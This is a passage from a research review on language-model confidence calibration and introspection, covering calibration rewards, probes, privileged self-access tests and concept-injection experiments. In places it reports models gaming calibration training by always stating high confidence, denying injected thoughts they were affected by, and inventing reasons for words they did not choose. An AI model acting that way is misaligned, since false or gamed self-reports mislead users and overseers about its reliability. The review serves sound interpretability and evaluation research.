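Calibration rewards improved both measures with almost no loss of accuracy. But much of the gain on the first test came from lowering confidence on all questions. A model that was right 62.1% of the time and always stated 62.1% confidence would have had a Brier score of 0.235. The trained model scored 0.21, so varying its confidence between questions accounts for only a small part of the improvement from 0.37. On the other sets, its calibration error was still 0.21, too high to treat its stated confidence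 as a probability.

The reward improved calibration more than the written analysis of uncertainty did. When the researchers told the model trained with this reward to skip the analysis, its calibration error on the first test rose from 0.03 to 0.09. Adding the analysis to the model trained with ordinary rewards reduced its error only from 0.37 to 0.34. Skipping the analysis also cut the average response from 249 tokens to 113, so a developer could keep most of the benefit with less than half the output.

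Another test checked whether the model's confidences in different answers to the same question were consistent. If only one answer can be right, they should add up to no more than 1. The totals stayed close to 1 on the kind of question used in training, but exceeded 1 on others. The model could therefore express high confidence in contradictory answers when asked the same question several times.

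In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 8B to give several answers in one response, each with its own confidence. The reward is the number of right answers minus the average Brier penalty. Given a patient with a fever who is coughing blood, the model might list tuberculosis at 40%, pneumonia at 30% and bronchitis at 30%. If only one answer can be right, a further rule requires the confidences to sum to at most 1. On medical diagnosis, where several answers could be acceptable, the average share of right answers was 0.77, compared with 0.65 for repeated sampling from a model trained to give one answer and a confidence. However, the top answer was right less often (0.43, compared with 0.55 for the single-answer model), so the method suits a user who wants a list of possibilities better than one who will act on the first.

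### What models learn about their accuracy

A model could earn calibration rewards in two ways. It could learn which topics it is good at, or it could learn to read some general sign of its own certainty. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, separated these possibilities in ten small open-weight models. They used multiple-choice questions on science, medicine and arithmetic, which the models answered directly without written reasoning. For each question, they defined a model's accuracy as the probability it gave to the right option. They measured its output consistency by how far its probabilities were concentrated on one option:

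consistency = 1 − H / ln M

Here H is the entropy of the probabilities and M is the number of options. Consistency is 0 if all options are equally likely and 1 if one option has all the probability.

The researchers then trained each model, together with a probe on its activations, to predict its accuracy before answering, and tested it on entire topics held out of the training data. Before training, the confidence the models stated in words had a correlation of 0.04 with their accuracy. After training, the probe's output had a correlation of 0.73 with accuracy, though some of this increase may come from using a probe instead of the models' words.

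On medical topics left out of training, the confidence Qwen3.5 9B was trained to report correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). On arithmetic, it correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84). The arithmetic test used easy multiplication, which closely resembled the additions, subtractions and harder multiplications in the training data. The medical training data contained nothing as similar to the held-out topics, such as ophthalmology. When the researchers tested the arithmetic-trained models on science and medicine, confidence also followed consistency.

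The same pattern appeared for individual questions. The more a question differed in meaning from the training questions, the more closely the model's confidence matched its consistency rather than its accuracy. Models learned to track consistency early in training, and only later learned how accurate they were on particular training questions. On science and medicine, this later learning did not carry over to the held-out topics.

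A confidence signal that follows consistency cannot detect an error that the model makes every time. Suppose a model gives 97% probability to one of four options and 1% to each of the others. Its consistency is about 0.88 whichever option is right, but its accuracy is 0.97 if the likeliest option is correct and 0.01 otherwise. The confidence signal will be high in both cases. Yax and colleagues found many such cases on the medical test. Qwen3.5 9B's confidence there never fell below 25%, the level of a random guess, even though the model gave the right option almost no probability on many questions.

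The probe might simply have read the option probabilities, which the network computes from its final activations. To test this, Yax and colleagues retrained the models with the probe halfway through the network. Its correlation with accuracy fell to 0.55, but confidence still followed consistency on science and medicine. The advantage for accuracy on arithmetic almost disappeared. The probe can therefore track consistency without reading the finished answer, but it seems to need information from later layers to track accuracy on familiar questions.

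The study does not prove that repeated errors are undetectable from inside the model. The probes in *Too Consistent to Detect* caught some of them, though less reliably than other errors, and did worse when moved to a new set of questions. Yax and colleagues also tested only small models with compressed weights, and did not let them reason. If a model writes an analysis of its uncertainty, the analysis might reveal, for example, that a confident answer conflicts with another fact the model has learned.

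A model's stated confidence can also be more informative than agreement among a few repeated samples. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) tested models from two families on 100 trivia questions. Without special training, the models' stated confidence distinguished correct from incorrect answers with AUROCs of 0.956 and 0.937, compared with 0.765 and 0.790 for agreement with three further samples. These figures are imprecise because the models made only nine and eight errors. All three further samples supported the wrong answer in four of the nine errors and two of the eight.

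### Training towards consistency

Some developers may want stated confidence to follow consistency, because this is what faithful calibration requires. A simple reward for it replaces the correctness label in the Brier penalty with the share c of repeated samples that agree with the answer:

reward = −(q − c)²

If the museum agent answers 1962 in six of ten samples, it earns the highest reward by reporting 60% confidence in that answer, whether or not 1962 is correct. Like the faithfulness score, this reward doesn't require graded answers, but it trains the model to report full confidence in an error that it repeats in every sample.

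Calibration rewards penalise a model for being confident in an answer that a grader marks wrong. On questions like those in training, the model can learn from this penalty. On unfamiliar questions, Yax and colleagues' results suggest that confidence will mostly follow the consistency of the model's answers, so calibration rewards and consistency-based training may produce similar behaviour.

A model could earn the maximum faithfulness reward by learning to repeat one answer and always claim certainty. Developers can prevent this by measuring c before training and keeping the answers fixed, or by rewarding correctness separately.

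Another approach is distillation, which trains a model to state in one response a confidence level that would otherwise take many samples to measure. Cacioli used this approach to produce the 5%-or-95% version of Gemma 3 4B described earlier. He sampled ten answers to each of 2,000 trivia questions and converted the number of right answers into a confidence target, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. If the model gave the same wrong answer ten times, its target was 5%, whereas a faithfulness reward would have taught it to state 100%.

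Cacioli had preregistered a plan to train only on the 1,107 questions where the model's most common answer was right, to avoid training it on false answers. This version failed, lowering the AUROC of stated confidence from 0.554 to 0.509, about chance, and accuracy by 7.6 percentage points. The filter had removed nearly all the examples with low confidence targets, so the model could do well in training by always stating 95%.

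He then repeated the training with all 2,000 questions, which raised the AUROC to 0.774. A control model trained on the same answers with shuffled confidence targets scored 0.501, so the gain came from matching the targets to the questions, not from practice with the format. This second experiment was not in the registered plan and used one small model, and the training reduced trivia accuracy from 57.2% to 49.7%. On multiple-choice questions from a different benchmark, AUROC rose only from 0.535 to 0.616. The weaker result on unfamiliar material agrees with Yax and colleagues' findings.

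### Fixed confidence habits in reasoning models

Reinforcement learning can run short of low-confidence examples even when nobody filters the data, because the model generates its own training examples. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) sampled ten responses per mathematics problem from Qwen3 8B, Gemma 4 E2B and OLMo 3 7B. Fewer than 5% of the responses stated a confidence below 50%, and the models used the same few high numbers for right and wrong answers.

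Training can only reinforce a number that the model sometimes produces. For a simplified model that chooses among fixed confidence values, Wang and colleagues show that the push towards or away from value i is:

πᵢ × (uᵢ − J)

Here πᵢ is the probability of stating that value, uᵢ is its expected reward and J is the average reward over all values. Suppose a model is correct on 30% of problems of some type, but states 95% confidence in 99% of its responses to them and 30% in the rest. Stating 30% has a much higher expected reward, but the push towards it is weak because its πᵢ is small. The push away from 95% is also weak, because J is almost the same as the expected reward for stating 95%.

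When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B with Damani and colleagues' reward, calibration error fell but AUROC did not improve. The model shifted between a few frequently used confidence values, which brought its average confidence closer to its accuracy without helping to separate right answers from wrong ones. Its success rate was 39.1% lower on a hard mathematics test than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. Damani and colleagues' own results for Qwen3 8B were similar on the kind of question used in training, where calibration rewards raised AUROC only from 0.53 to 0.58, a much smaller gain than for the older Qwen2.5 7B. On other question sets, AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.71, so relying on a few values does not prevent all improvement.

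Wang and colleagues proposed teaching the model a wider range of confidence values before reinforcement learning begins. They sample 50 responses to each problem and give each response a confidence target halfway between the model's success rate on the problem and that response's result, which is 1 if right and 0 if wrong. If the model solves a problem in 30 of 50 attempts, the right responses get a target of 0.8 and the wrong ones 0.3. The targets still average 0.6, the model's success rate, but the model also learns to distinguish between its good and bad attempts.

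The model solved many problems every time or never, so 61% of these targets were exactly 0 or 1. To correct this imbalance, the researchers select equal numbers of responses for each target value. They train the model to reproduce the reasoning and answers only from correct responses, but use both correct and incorrect ones to teach confidence. This avoids the problem that Cacioli's filter was meant to solve and keeps the low-confidence examples. Across 16 benchmarks and five reinforcement learning methods, the extra stage reduced calibration error and improved discrimination, while accuracy stayed about the same.

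## Whether a model knows things about itself that an observer cannot

A model's confidence may be accurate but reflect only how hard a question looks, which another system could judge just as well. Privileged access is information a system has about itself that an outside observer cannot get from the same inputs and outputs. The idea comes from the philosophy of mind. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger, which people can recognize in themselves without watching how they behave. If language models have such access, their reports could reveal things about their reliability that another model could not work out from the text.

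### Comparing a model with an observer

To test for privileged access, researchers compare how well a model predicts its own behaviour with how well a second model predicts it from the same evidence. If both do equally well, the first model's accuracy, however high, is not evidence of privileged access.

*Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) proposes a "lightweight" definition of introspection that doesn't require an advantage over observers. An accurate report of an internal state counts if that state helped to cause the report. In the paper's case study, a model wrote a sentence about elephants and then judged from the sentence whether its temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a program picks tokens, was high or low. Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, object that the same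 definition would cover a person who reports a fever after reading a thermometer that someone used on them while they slept. They require a process more reliable than any that a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less.

A repeat of the temperature experiment tested two GPT-4 models and two Gemini models. After writing a "crazy" sentence on request, the models nearly always reported a high temperature, regardless of the actual setting, and after writing a factual one they reported a low temperature. They judged the temperature of their own sentences no better than other models did. This shows that the models were guessing from style, but temperature is a poor test of whether a model has access to its own internal states. The sampling program applies temperature after the network has computed its probabilities, so the network can detect the setting only through text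 that the observer also sees.

In 2024, Binder and colleagues found evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves that observers lack. They trained each model to predict features of its own answers to hypothetical prompts, such as the second character, and trained other models on the same facts about its behaviour. Each model predicted itself better than the others predicted it. The ability appeared only after this training and did not extend to more complex tasks.

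Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, point out that a second model may be worse at imitating the first even if neither has privileged access, because the two differ in what they have learned and in what they learn easily. A fairer comparison would use an observer nearly identical to the model it predicts.

They tested this with 21 open models, which had between 1.5 billion and 405 billion parameters. For pairs of sentences that differed in grammar, they measured each model's direct preference:

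direct preference = log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2)

They also asked the model which sentence was better English, or whether each was acceptable, and measured how strongly its reply favoured the first sentence. If a model has privileged access, its replies should match its own direct preferences better than they match the preferences of a very similar model, such as a copy trained from different random starting weights.

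The replies showed no such advantage. On the 294 pairs on which models disagreed enough, the correlation between replies and direct preferences never exceeded 0.25, even when both came from the same model. It was only 0.03 lower, on average, when they came from unrelated models. The same pattern appeared when models chose the next word in a text, including in nonsense sentences with no correct continuation.

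Privileged access is also hard to detect when the observer is nearly identical to the model. Suppose a model's replies depend on its own direct preferences plus random error, and correlate with those preferences at r. If the observer's direct preferences correlate with the model's at s, the replies should correlate with the observer's preferences at r × s. With r = 0.25 and s = 0.95, that is 0.2375, only 0.0125 below r, and a statistical control for similarity would remove that gap. Finding no gap is therefore weak evidence against privileged access. The low correlation between each model's replies and its own preferences matters more, because it means the replies contained little of the information in the model's own probabilities.

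*Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) found that, without special training, models predicted their own behaviour better on average than other models did (p = 0.021). The study tested models such as GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 3.3 70B on four tasks, including predicting a particular word of a future reply and guessing a secret word from clues written by another copy of the same model. However, the researchers chose tasks on which different models behave differently, and did not use near-identical observers. A model may also guess the secret word just because both copies associate the same words.

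An observer can also be much simpler than a language model. In earlier experiments, researchers sorted sentences into two groups according to a model's activations, showed the model labelled examples, and asked it to label new sentences. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) reports that classifiers trained only on the numbers that represent the input words before the network processes them matched or beat Llama 3.1 8B and 70B at predicting the labels. When the researchers based the labels on an arbitrary direction in the activations instead of a meaningful grouping, the models did little better than always choosing the more common label. Accurate labelling in the original task was therefore not evidence that the models had read their own activations.

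### Two games that avoid self-report

Because models can imitate human self-descriptions, *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) adapted tests from research on animals, which cannot describe their uncertainty but can decline a hard trial. In a baseline test, 17 models answered 447 graduate-level science questions and 500 factual questions, each in multiple-choice and short-answer versions.

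In the Delegate Game, the model sees 50 earlier questions, its own answers to them, and which ones a teammate got right. It must then answer each new question or delegate it to the teammate, to get as many right answers as possible for the team. A model that can detect its own uncertainty should tend to delegate questions it got wrong in the baseline test.

Surface cues could produce the same behaviour. Suppose a model delegates every long question full of chemical formulas. If it usually gets such questions wrong, it will mostly be delegating questions it would have got wrong, but an observer could apply the same rule without knowing anything about the model's internal state.

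Ackerman controlled for this with partial correlations, which measure how closely two things are related after removing what other variables explain. These included subject, human ratings of difficulty where available, question length and the share of non-letter characters. For models that supplied token probabilities, they also included the model's own estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer.

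With these controls, many models still delegated more of the questions they had got wrong, but the effect was weak. The largest partial correlation for any model on any question set was 0.3, which corresponds to 9% of the variation left after the controls. When Ackerman replaced correctness with the entropy of the model's answer probabilities, the largest partial correlation rose to nearly 0.5. Entropy is a better test of whether a model uses its own uncertainty, because a model that is confidently wrong has no internal reason to delegate.

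The models' decisions were often related to surface cues at least as closely as to correctness or entropy, and some of these cues misled them. For example, several models delegated more questions with numerical answers, although they were better than average at answering them. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet helped its team outscore the better of its two players working alone, by 5.4 percentage points on the science questions and 8.6 on the factual ones.

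The game's format could also create a link between uncertainty and delegation. The model writes either an answer or a code for "delegate" in the same place. If one answer has a 90% probability there, at most 10% remains for the code, so the model will answer without any separate assessment of its confidence. Ackerman therefore ran a version in which the model wrote its decision first and its answer later. The link weakened, but most of the models tested still showed it.

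The controls mainly cover what makes a question hard for people, which may differ from what makes it hard for language models in general. The game also had no observer model to predict the same decisions. The results are good evidence that models can act on some signal of difficulty without stating it, but they don't rule out the concern from *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* that the signal isn't specific to the model.

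The Second Chance Game tests whether a model can anticipate its own answer. The model sees a baseline question again, but not what it answered. The prompt states that its earlier answer was wrong, whether or not this is true, and asks for a different one. Since small changes in a prompt can change a model's answer anyway, Ackerman also used a neutral prompt, which stated that the earlier response had been lost in transmission. The score is:

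(change rate in game − change rate with neutral prompt) / (1 − change rate with neutral prompt)

For example, a model that changes 20% of its answers with the neutral prompt and 50% in the game scores 0.3/0.8, or about 0.38. A perfect score is 1, and the best models scored only about 0.5.

A model could raise its score without anticipating anything, by choosing at random, picking implausible options or making its choices more variable. Ackerman checked for each strategy in the models that supplied token probabilities. A model passed if it corrected more of its earlier errors than chance would predict, usually switched to its second most likely baseline answer, and did not become more uncertain overall. Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini passed every check on both multiple-choice sets.

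These checks don't rule out that a model could be taking the message as a hint that the most obvious answer is wrong and choosing the next best, which requires no knowledge of what it said before. The models were also more likely to change answers they had been unsure of at baseline. If they were predicting their baseline answers, the ones they were sure of should have been the easiest to avoid.

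### Learned habits and preferences

Models can sometimes describe habits they acquired in training. Betley and colleagues trained models to make risky choices. When asked about their attitude to risk, the models described themselves as risk-seeking, according to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026). In another experiment, models trained to write insecure code could say that their code was insecure. Song, Mahowald and Hu suggest that the models may have drawn on associations in their pretraining data, where insecure code may appear alongside descriptions of it.

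These reports could come from live access to whatever drives the model's choices, or from stored self-knowledge, a description of itself that the model learned in training. Similarly, a person might call themselves impatient because they notice their impatience now, or because they have long believed they are.

Follow-up experiments narrowed down the mechanism but did not settle the question. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) reports that a single vector in the activations, specific to the habit, can capture the effect. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* describes a related experiment in which models that learned to seek risk only through an added vector could still report the habit. It presents this as evidence that the reports rely partly on introspection. But a vector that represents risk could directly influence both the choices and the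 description, so the two could agree without either depending on the other.

Plunkett and colleagues' *Self-Interpretability* (2025) rules out more of the alternatives by using random preferences. The researchers trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini to make choices for 100 imaginary people, each choosing one kind of thing, such as flats, fridges or holidays. Every option had five attributes, and each person had a random weight between −100 and 100 for each attribute. The training examples included the choices but not the weights. In a new conversation without those examples, the researchers asked the models how heavily they weighted each attribute.

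Singh and colleagues summarise the results as correlations between the weights that the models reported and those that actually drove their choices.

| | GPT-4o | GPT-4o Mini |
|---|---|---|
| Trained weights, before practice at reporting | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Trained weights, after practice | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Models' original weights, before practice | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Models' original weights, after practice | 0.71 | 0.70 |

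The models practiced on examples of accurate reports about other kinds of choice. General knowledge could not explain their reports about the trained weights, because guesses by ordinary versions of the models correlated with those weights at only 0.10 and −0.01. Practice improved reports about the original weights, which the researchers had not trained. This suggests that the models learned something more general than a list of preferences.

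However, Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that the first round of training may also have stored facts about the preferences, which the models later retrieved. The study concerns stable traits, so it does not show that a model can observe how it makes a particular choice. Whether the model has privileged access also depends on the observer. One who sees only the new conversation cannot know the preference weights, but one who can ask the model to make many choices can estimate them, as the researchers did.

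Newer models may be better at describing their own choices without special training. In *Worth the Weight*, 436 people and several models chose between homes that differed in six attributes, then reported how much each attribute had mattered. GPT-4o's reports matched its choices significantly less well than people's reports matched theirs, while those of GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash were at least as accurate as people's. But because these preferences were not random, a model that knows what home buyers usually value could describe its own choices well if they follow the usual pattern. Nisbett and Wilson thought people rely on this kind of general theory. The result is therefore weaker evidence of privileged access than Plunkett and colleagues' experiment.

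### Simulation, inference and inspection

An accurate self-report can arise in at least four ways, and they predict different results.

| Explanation | Where the report comes from | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Outside inference | The visible text and general knowledge | The model outperforms a near-identical observer with the same evidence |
| Stored self-knowledge | A description of itself learned in training | The report changes as soon as the internal state changes, without further training |
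| Simulation | Working out the answer it would give | The report is accurate about something that the answer does not reveal |
| Inspection | A representation of its own internal state | The report follows a related signal when the two come apart |

Simulation may explain Binder and colleagues' result. A model can predict the second character of its answer by computing the answer internally and reading off the character. This gives it an advantage over an observer that would compute a different answer, but it requires only the ability to answer the question. Singh and colleagues therefore hold that introspection in a strong sense requires both privileged access and second-order computation, in which the model represents something about its own internal state, for example, that it guessed an answer.

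A model that can report its own internal states has been compared to a program that can describe the values in its memory as well as use them. Every language model uses its activations to produce text, so a report can depend on them without being about them. Stronger evidence of self-knowledge would be an internal signal that responds to many kinds of uncertainty, remains distinct from the cues that usually trigger it, and helps the model decide when to hedge.

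Some philosophers require less for self-knowledge. On one view that Singh and colleagues describe, people know their own minds by the same kind of inference they use to understand others. For someone deciding whether to rely on a model's answer, the comparison with an observer may matter more than what counts as self-knowledge. A self-report adds information only if an observer cannot predict the model's errors just as well, and in that case it is useful even if it comes from simulation.

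The comparison also works for reports about internal states. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) suggests training a different model to predict the first model's reports. If it succeeds, the reports do not require privileged access. A second problem is that a report can be accurate because it follows something that usually accompanies the state, rather than the state itself. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (Rubin, Timmel and colleagues, 2026) also emphasises this risk. To detect this, researchers need to change the state while keeping the text the same. One way is concept injection, which adds a vector representing a concept to the model's activations.

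In *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, Geiping (2026) studied internal states that arise in normal use and that the text does not reveal. Some models divide their layers into many small networks, called experts, and use only a few for each token. Geiping trained several open models to answer questions such as which expert a given layer had ranked highest for the word "cat". The correct answers came from the model's current activations, and the training gave less weight to answers that could be predicted from a table of words and their usual experts.

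The models learned to report most of these states, though accuracy varied widely. Training also changed which experts the models used, and when it did, they mostly reported the current expert rather than the earlier one. This is evidence that the models were not relying on stored self-knowledge, although they were still being trained as the experts changed.

A stricter test used cases where two experts were almost tied. Tiny rounding differences could then change which expert the network selected, even when the text stayed the same, depending on whether the computer processed several requests together. The models usually named one of the two experts, but did no better than chance at identifying which one the network had selected. They may have been estimating the selection from nearby activations instead of reading it directly.

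## Whether models can detect changes to their own internal states

In concept injection, researchers insert a concept into a model's activations without changing the text, then ask whether the model detects anything. The change can't be worked out from the conversation. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic introduced the test in late 2025, in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, and tried it on nine Claude models. The two most capable, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, sometimes reported the change and named the concept, but failed on most trials. Researchers have since argued about whether this is introspection or a reaction to anything unusual.

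### Lindsey's experiment

To make the vector for a concept such as bread, Lindsey gave the model the prompt "Tell me about bread" and recorded its activations at one layer, on the last token before its reply. He then subtracted the average activations for the same prompt with other words:

v = a(bread) − average of a(other words)

The subtraction removes what the prompts share and leaves what is specific to bread. He made vectors this way for 50 randomly chosen words.

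In the test, the model read a message from a researcher who could inject "thoughts" into its network and would do so on half the trials. The message ended by asking whether the model detected an injected thought and, if so, what it was about. From the line break before this question to the end of the reply, a program added the vector to the activations h at every token:

h → h + α × v

Here α sets the strength. Injection worked best about two-thirds of the way through the network, at strengths of 2 and 4.

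Another Claude model graded the replies. A reply counted as a success if it was coherent, reported an injected thought before mentioning the concept, and named the right concept. Without the ordering requirement, a model could pass by writing "bread" because of the injection, then reading its own word and inferring that something was wrong.

At the best injection layer and strength, Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the released models claimed to detect one. That result is consistent with a false-alarm rate of up to about 3%, which is still far below 20%.

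The model usually missed weak injections, while strong ones made it ramble about the concept or write nonsense. Sometimes it denied an injection even though the injection affected its reply. With the vector for "ocean", one reply began, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm". In successful replies, the model often described how the thought felt, but the experiment could not check those descriptions.

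Lindsey tested two simpler explanations. The vectors did not increase "yes" answers to unrelated questions whose normal answer was "no", as would be expected if they made the model more likely to answer "yes" to anything. Opus 4.1 also still succeeded on 18% of 50 trials when the prompt invited it to discuss any concept if it detected nothing. This tested whether the model claimed to detect a thought because doing so gave it a reason to mention the concept.

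Opus 4.1 reported a thought at a similar rate whether researchers added or subtracted a concept vector, but the words it named after subtraction followed no pattern. This was an early hint that detecting a change and naming it are separate abilities. Random vectors had to be much larger to have any effect, and even then the model detected only nine in 100.

### Four criteria for introspection

Lindsey counts a model's description of its own state as introspective awareness if it meets four criteria.

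| Criterion | Requirement | Example of a report that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The description is true | Claiming to know a fact that the model does not know |
| Grounding | The description would change if the state changed | Calling itself a language model only because it learned to in training |
| Internality | The state affects the description by a route inside the network, not through text the model has written | Noticing an obsession with bread after writing several sentences about it |
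| Metacognitive representation | The model registers something about its state before describing it | Completing "I am thinking about" with whichever word the injection makes likely |

Injection tests grounding directly, because the researcher controls the state. Requiring detection to come first addresses internality. The last criterion is the hardest to test. A vector for bread makes the word "bread" more likely, but there is no obvious reason it would make "yes, I detect an injected thought" more likely. Some further step must turn the presence of the bread concept into a judgment that something is out of place. Lindsey treats this as indirect evidence that the last criterion is met, but does not identify the representation itself.

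### Telling its own words from planted ones

A second experiment tested whether models consult their activations when nobody asks them to introspect. The model read a sentence and was asked to reply with the first word that came to mind, but Lindsey filled in the reply himself with an unrelated word such as "bread". When he asked whether it had meant to say the word, the model usually apologised and called it an accident.

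He then repeated the test, injecting the vector for bread while the model read the sentence, before the planted reply. Opus 4.1 apologised less often, and sometimes invented a reason for having thought of bread. The effect depended on the vector matching the planted word, and injecting it after the reply did not work. The model seems to judge whether a word was its own partly from its earlier activations, not just from the text. The effect was strongest slightly past the middle of the network, at an earlier layer than the one that worked best in the first experiment. This suggests that a different mechanism is involved.

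The reply was based on an internal state, but it was false because the model had not chosen the word. The reasons the model invented resemble those given by the shoppers in Nisbett and Wilson's study.

Models also had some control over their activations. When Lindsey told them to think about aquariums while copying out an unrelated sentence, they represented aquariums more strongly than when he told them not to.

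### A default answer of "no"

Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, traced how Google's open model Gemma 3 27B detects concepts injected into its activations. They injected 500 concepts at layer 37 of 62. The model reported an injected thought on about 39% of these trials and never reported one when nothing was injected. To test separately whether the model could name the concept, they began its reply with "Yes, I detect an injected thought". It then named the right concept on about 58% of trials.

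The mechanism resembles the one that makes Claude decline questions about unfamiliar people. "Gate" features in the later layers favour the answer "no" by default. An injection activates other features, called evidence carriers, soon after the layer where it enters, and these suppress the gates. There are hundreds of thousands of evidence carriers, and different concepts activate different ones.

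When the researchers returned the most important gates to their normal activity during an injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. Correct naming of the injected thought fell only from 57.7% to 46.2%, so naming mostly relies on a different mechanism. The researchers also copied the gates' suppressed activity into trials with no injection. The model then reported an injected thought up to 25.1% of the time, which confirms that its reports depend on the gates.

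For pairs of easily detected concepts, Macar and colleagues took the difference between the two concept vectors and injected both it and its opposite. In 23.3% of pairs, both injections led the model to report a thought. If a single direction in the activations caused all the "yes" answers, a vector and its opposite could not both produce them, so detection involves more than a simple push towards "yes".

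Models' ability to detect changes to their internal states depends on training after pretraining. The pretrained version of Gemma claimed to detect a thought on about 40% of trials whether or not there was one. In OLMo 3.1 32B, whose developers publish copies from each stage of training, the ability first appeared after direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one. In a controlled comparison, the detection rate was 14.4 percentage points above the false-alarm rate after this training, but 13.5 points below it after training on the preferred answers alone. The ability did not require training pairs on any particular subject, so it does not seem to come from examples about introspection.

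Training may also teach models to deny having thoughts. Macar and colleagues removed the direction in Gemma's activations that drives refusals. With weaker injections, this raised the detection rate for injected concepts from 10.8% to 63.8% and the false alarm rate from 0% to 7.3%. Adding a single trained vector raised detection by 75 percentage points on concepts not used to train it, with no false alarms. Macar and colleagues argue that the vector mostly strengthens an existing ability. Singh and colleagues exclude specially trained models from their tests because such training could instead create a mechanism just for this task.

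### Locating the change

In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (September 2026), Zou, Sun and colleagues asked models to locate an injected concept. Each prompt contained ten labelled words, and the researchers injected the concept at one of them or at none. They read the model's answer from its first output token. A model cannot identify the right word in this test through a general tendency to say "yes".

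The researchers traced the answers to attention heads, the units that carry out attention within a layer. In the middle layers, 32 "gate heads" affect whether the model reports a change, while one or two "router heads" in a later layer influence the position it names. To separate these roles, the researchers gave the gate heads activity from an injection at one position and the router heads activity from an injection at another.

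| | Qwen3 4B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct position, with injection | 54% | 44% | 66% |
| Correct "none", without injection | 89% | 63% | 88% |
| Mixed test: named the router heads' position | 38% | 38% | 40% |
| Mixed test: named the gate heads' position | 3% | 3% | 5% |

Guessing among the ten positions would be right 10% of the time. Zou and colleagues kept only the 300 concepts that each model had located best in earlier trials, so accuracy for a randomly chosen concept would probably be lower. Llama also reported a position in more than a third of the trials with no injection.

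Macar and colleagues had found that no single attention head mattered much in Gemma. The difference may come from the task. To name a position, a model must use attention to carry information from that position to the place where it answers. Both studies found a mechanism that controls whether the model reports a change and a partly separate one that supplies the details.

The size of an injection does not fully explain whether a model reports it. Easily located concepts caused only slightly larger changes in the gate heads than other concepts did. The bigger difference was that these changes better matched the information the heads were already set up to read.

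### Detection that depends on the prompt

Lindsey's injection continued while the model wrote its answer. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected a concept only while the model processed an earlier exchange and switched the injection off before asking about it, so the model could detect the concept only from traces in the stored activations. They used Qwen2.5-Coder 32B and measured the probability it gave to "yes".

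With a short description of the experiment, that probability was 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one. The researchers then added the abstract of Lindsey's paper and a document explaining how information from earlier activations can reach later ones. The probability rose to 0.8% without an injection and 39.9% with one.

The network contained more information than its answers showed. The researchers used the logit lens, which converts activations from earlier layers into token probabilities as if they came from the last layer. On injected trials, the probability of "yes" was close to 100% near layer 60 of 64, but it dropped sharply in the last two or three layers. The gates described by Macar and colleagues are one possible cause, though nobody has tested them in this model.

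Qwen could also choose the injected concept from a shuffled list of nine. The researchers measured success by mutual information, which is 0 bits for guessing and about 3.17 bits for perfect choices. The score rose from 0.61 bits to 1.05 with the document and reached 1.66 with the best prompt. Even then, the model always missed "cats" and "bread" but identified "programming" almost every time.

Results with other prompts cast doubt on whether the document taught Qwen to introspect. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues measured accuracy as the average of the success rates with and without an injection, so guessing scores 50%. Qwen scored 70% when given both the correct explanation and the document. It scored 84% when the document was replaced with meaningless filler and the prompt asked vaguely whether any concept seemed "particularly salient". It also scored 84% with the real document when the prompt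 falsely said that the researchers had retrained its weights, so it evidently could not tell what kind of change they had made. In Llama 3.3 70B, the document lowered accuracy from 75% to 38% instead of raising it.

Injection also made the model more likely to answer "yes" to unrelated questions that it found confusing, such as whether snakes have eyelids. The probability of "yes" rose by up to 26 percentage points for these questions and up to 39 for questions about injection. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues conclude that the model can report an intervention, but they do not claim that it monitors its own thinking.

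### Detecting an anomaly without knowing what it is

Lederman and Mahowald, in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, argue that models can detect that something is wrong without knowing what. According to Macar and colleagues' summary of their experiments on open models, models that noticed an injected concept often made up what it was. Lederman and Mahowald also propose that a model could notice an injection without inspecting any internal state, because a model pushed towards bread expects text about bread, which makes an ordinary prompt surprising. They found that this explains some but not all of the detections.

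Their argument also applies to Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' list of nine concepts. If the model chooses the right concept, this shows that the injection still affects the network, but not that the model recognises it as an injection. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this.

Singh and colleagues raise a different objection to Lindsey's design. Every trial is either normal or injected, so "someone changed my activations" and "something is unusual" are true on exactly the same trials. To separate the two claims, they added trials with no injection in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept and that everything it wanted to say related to that concept.

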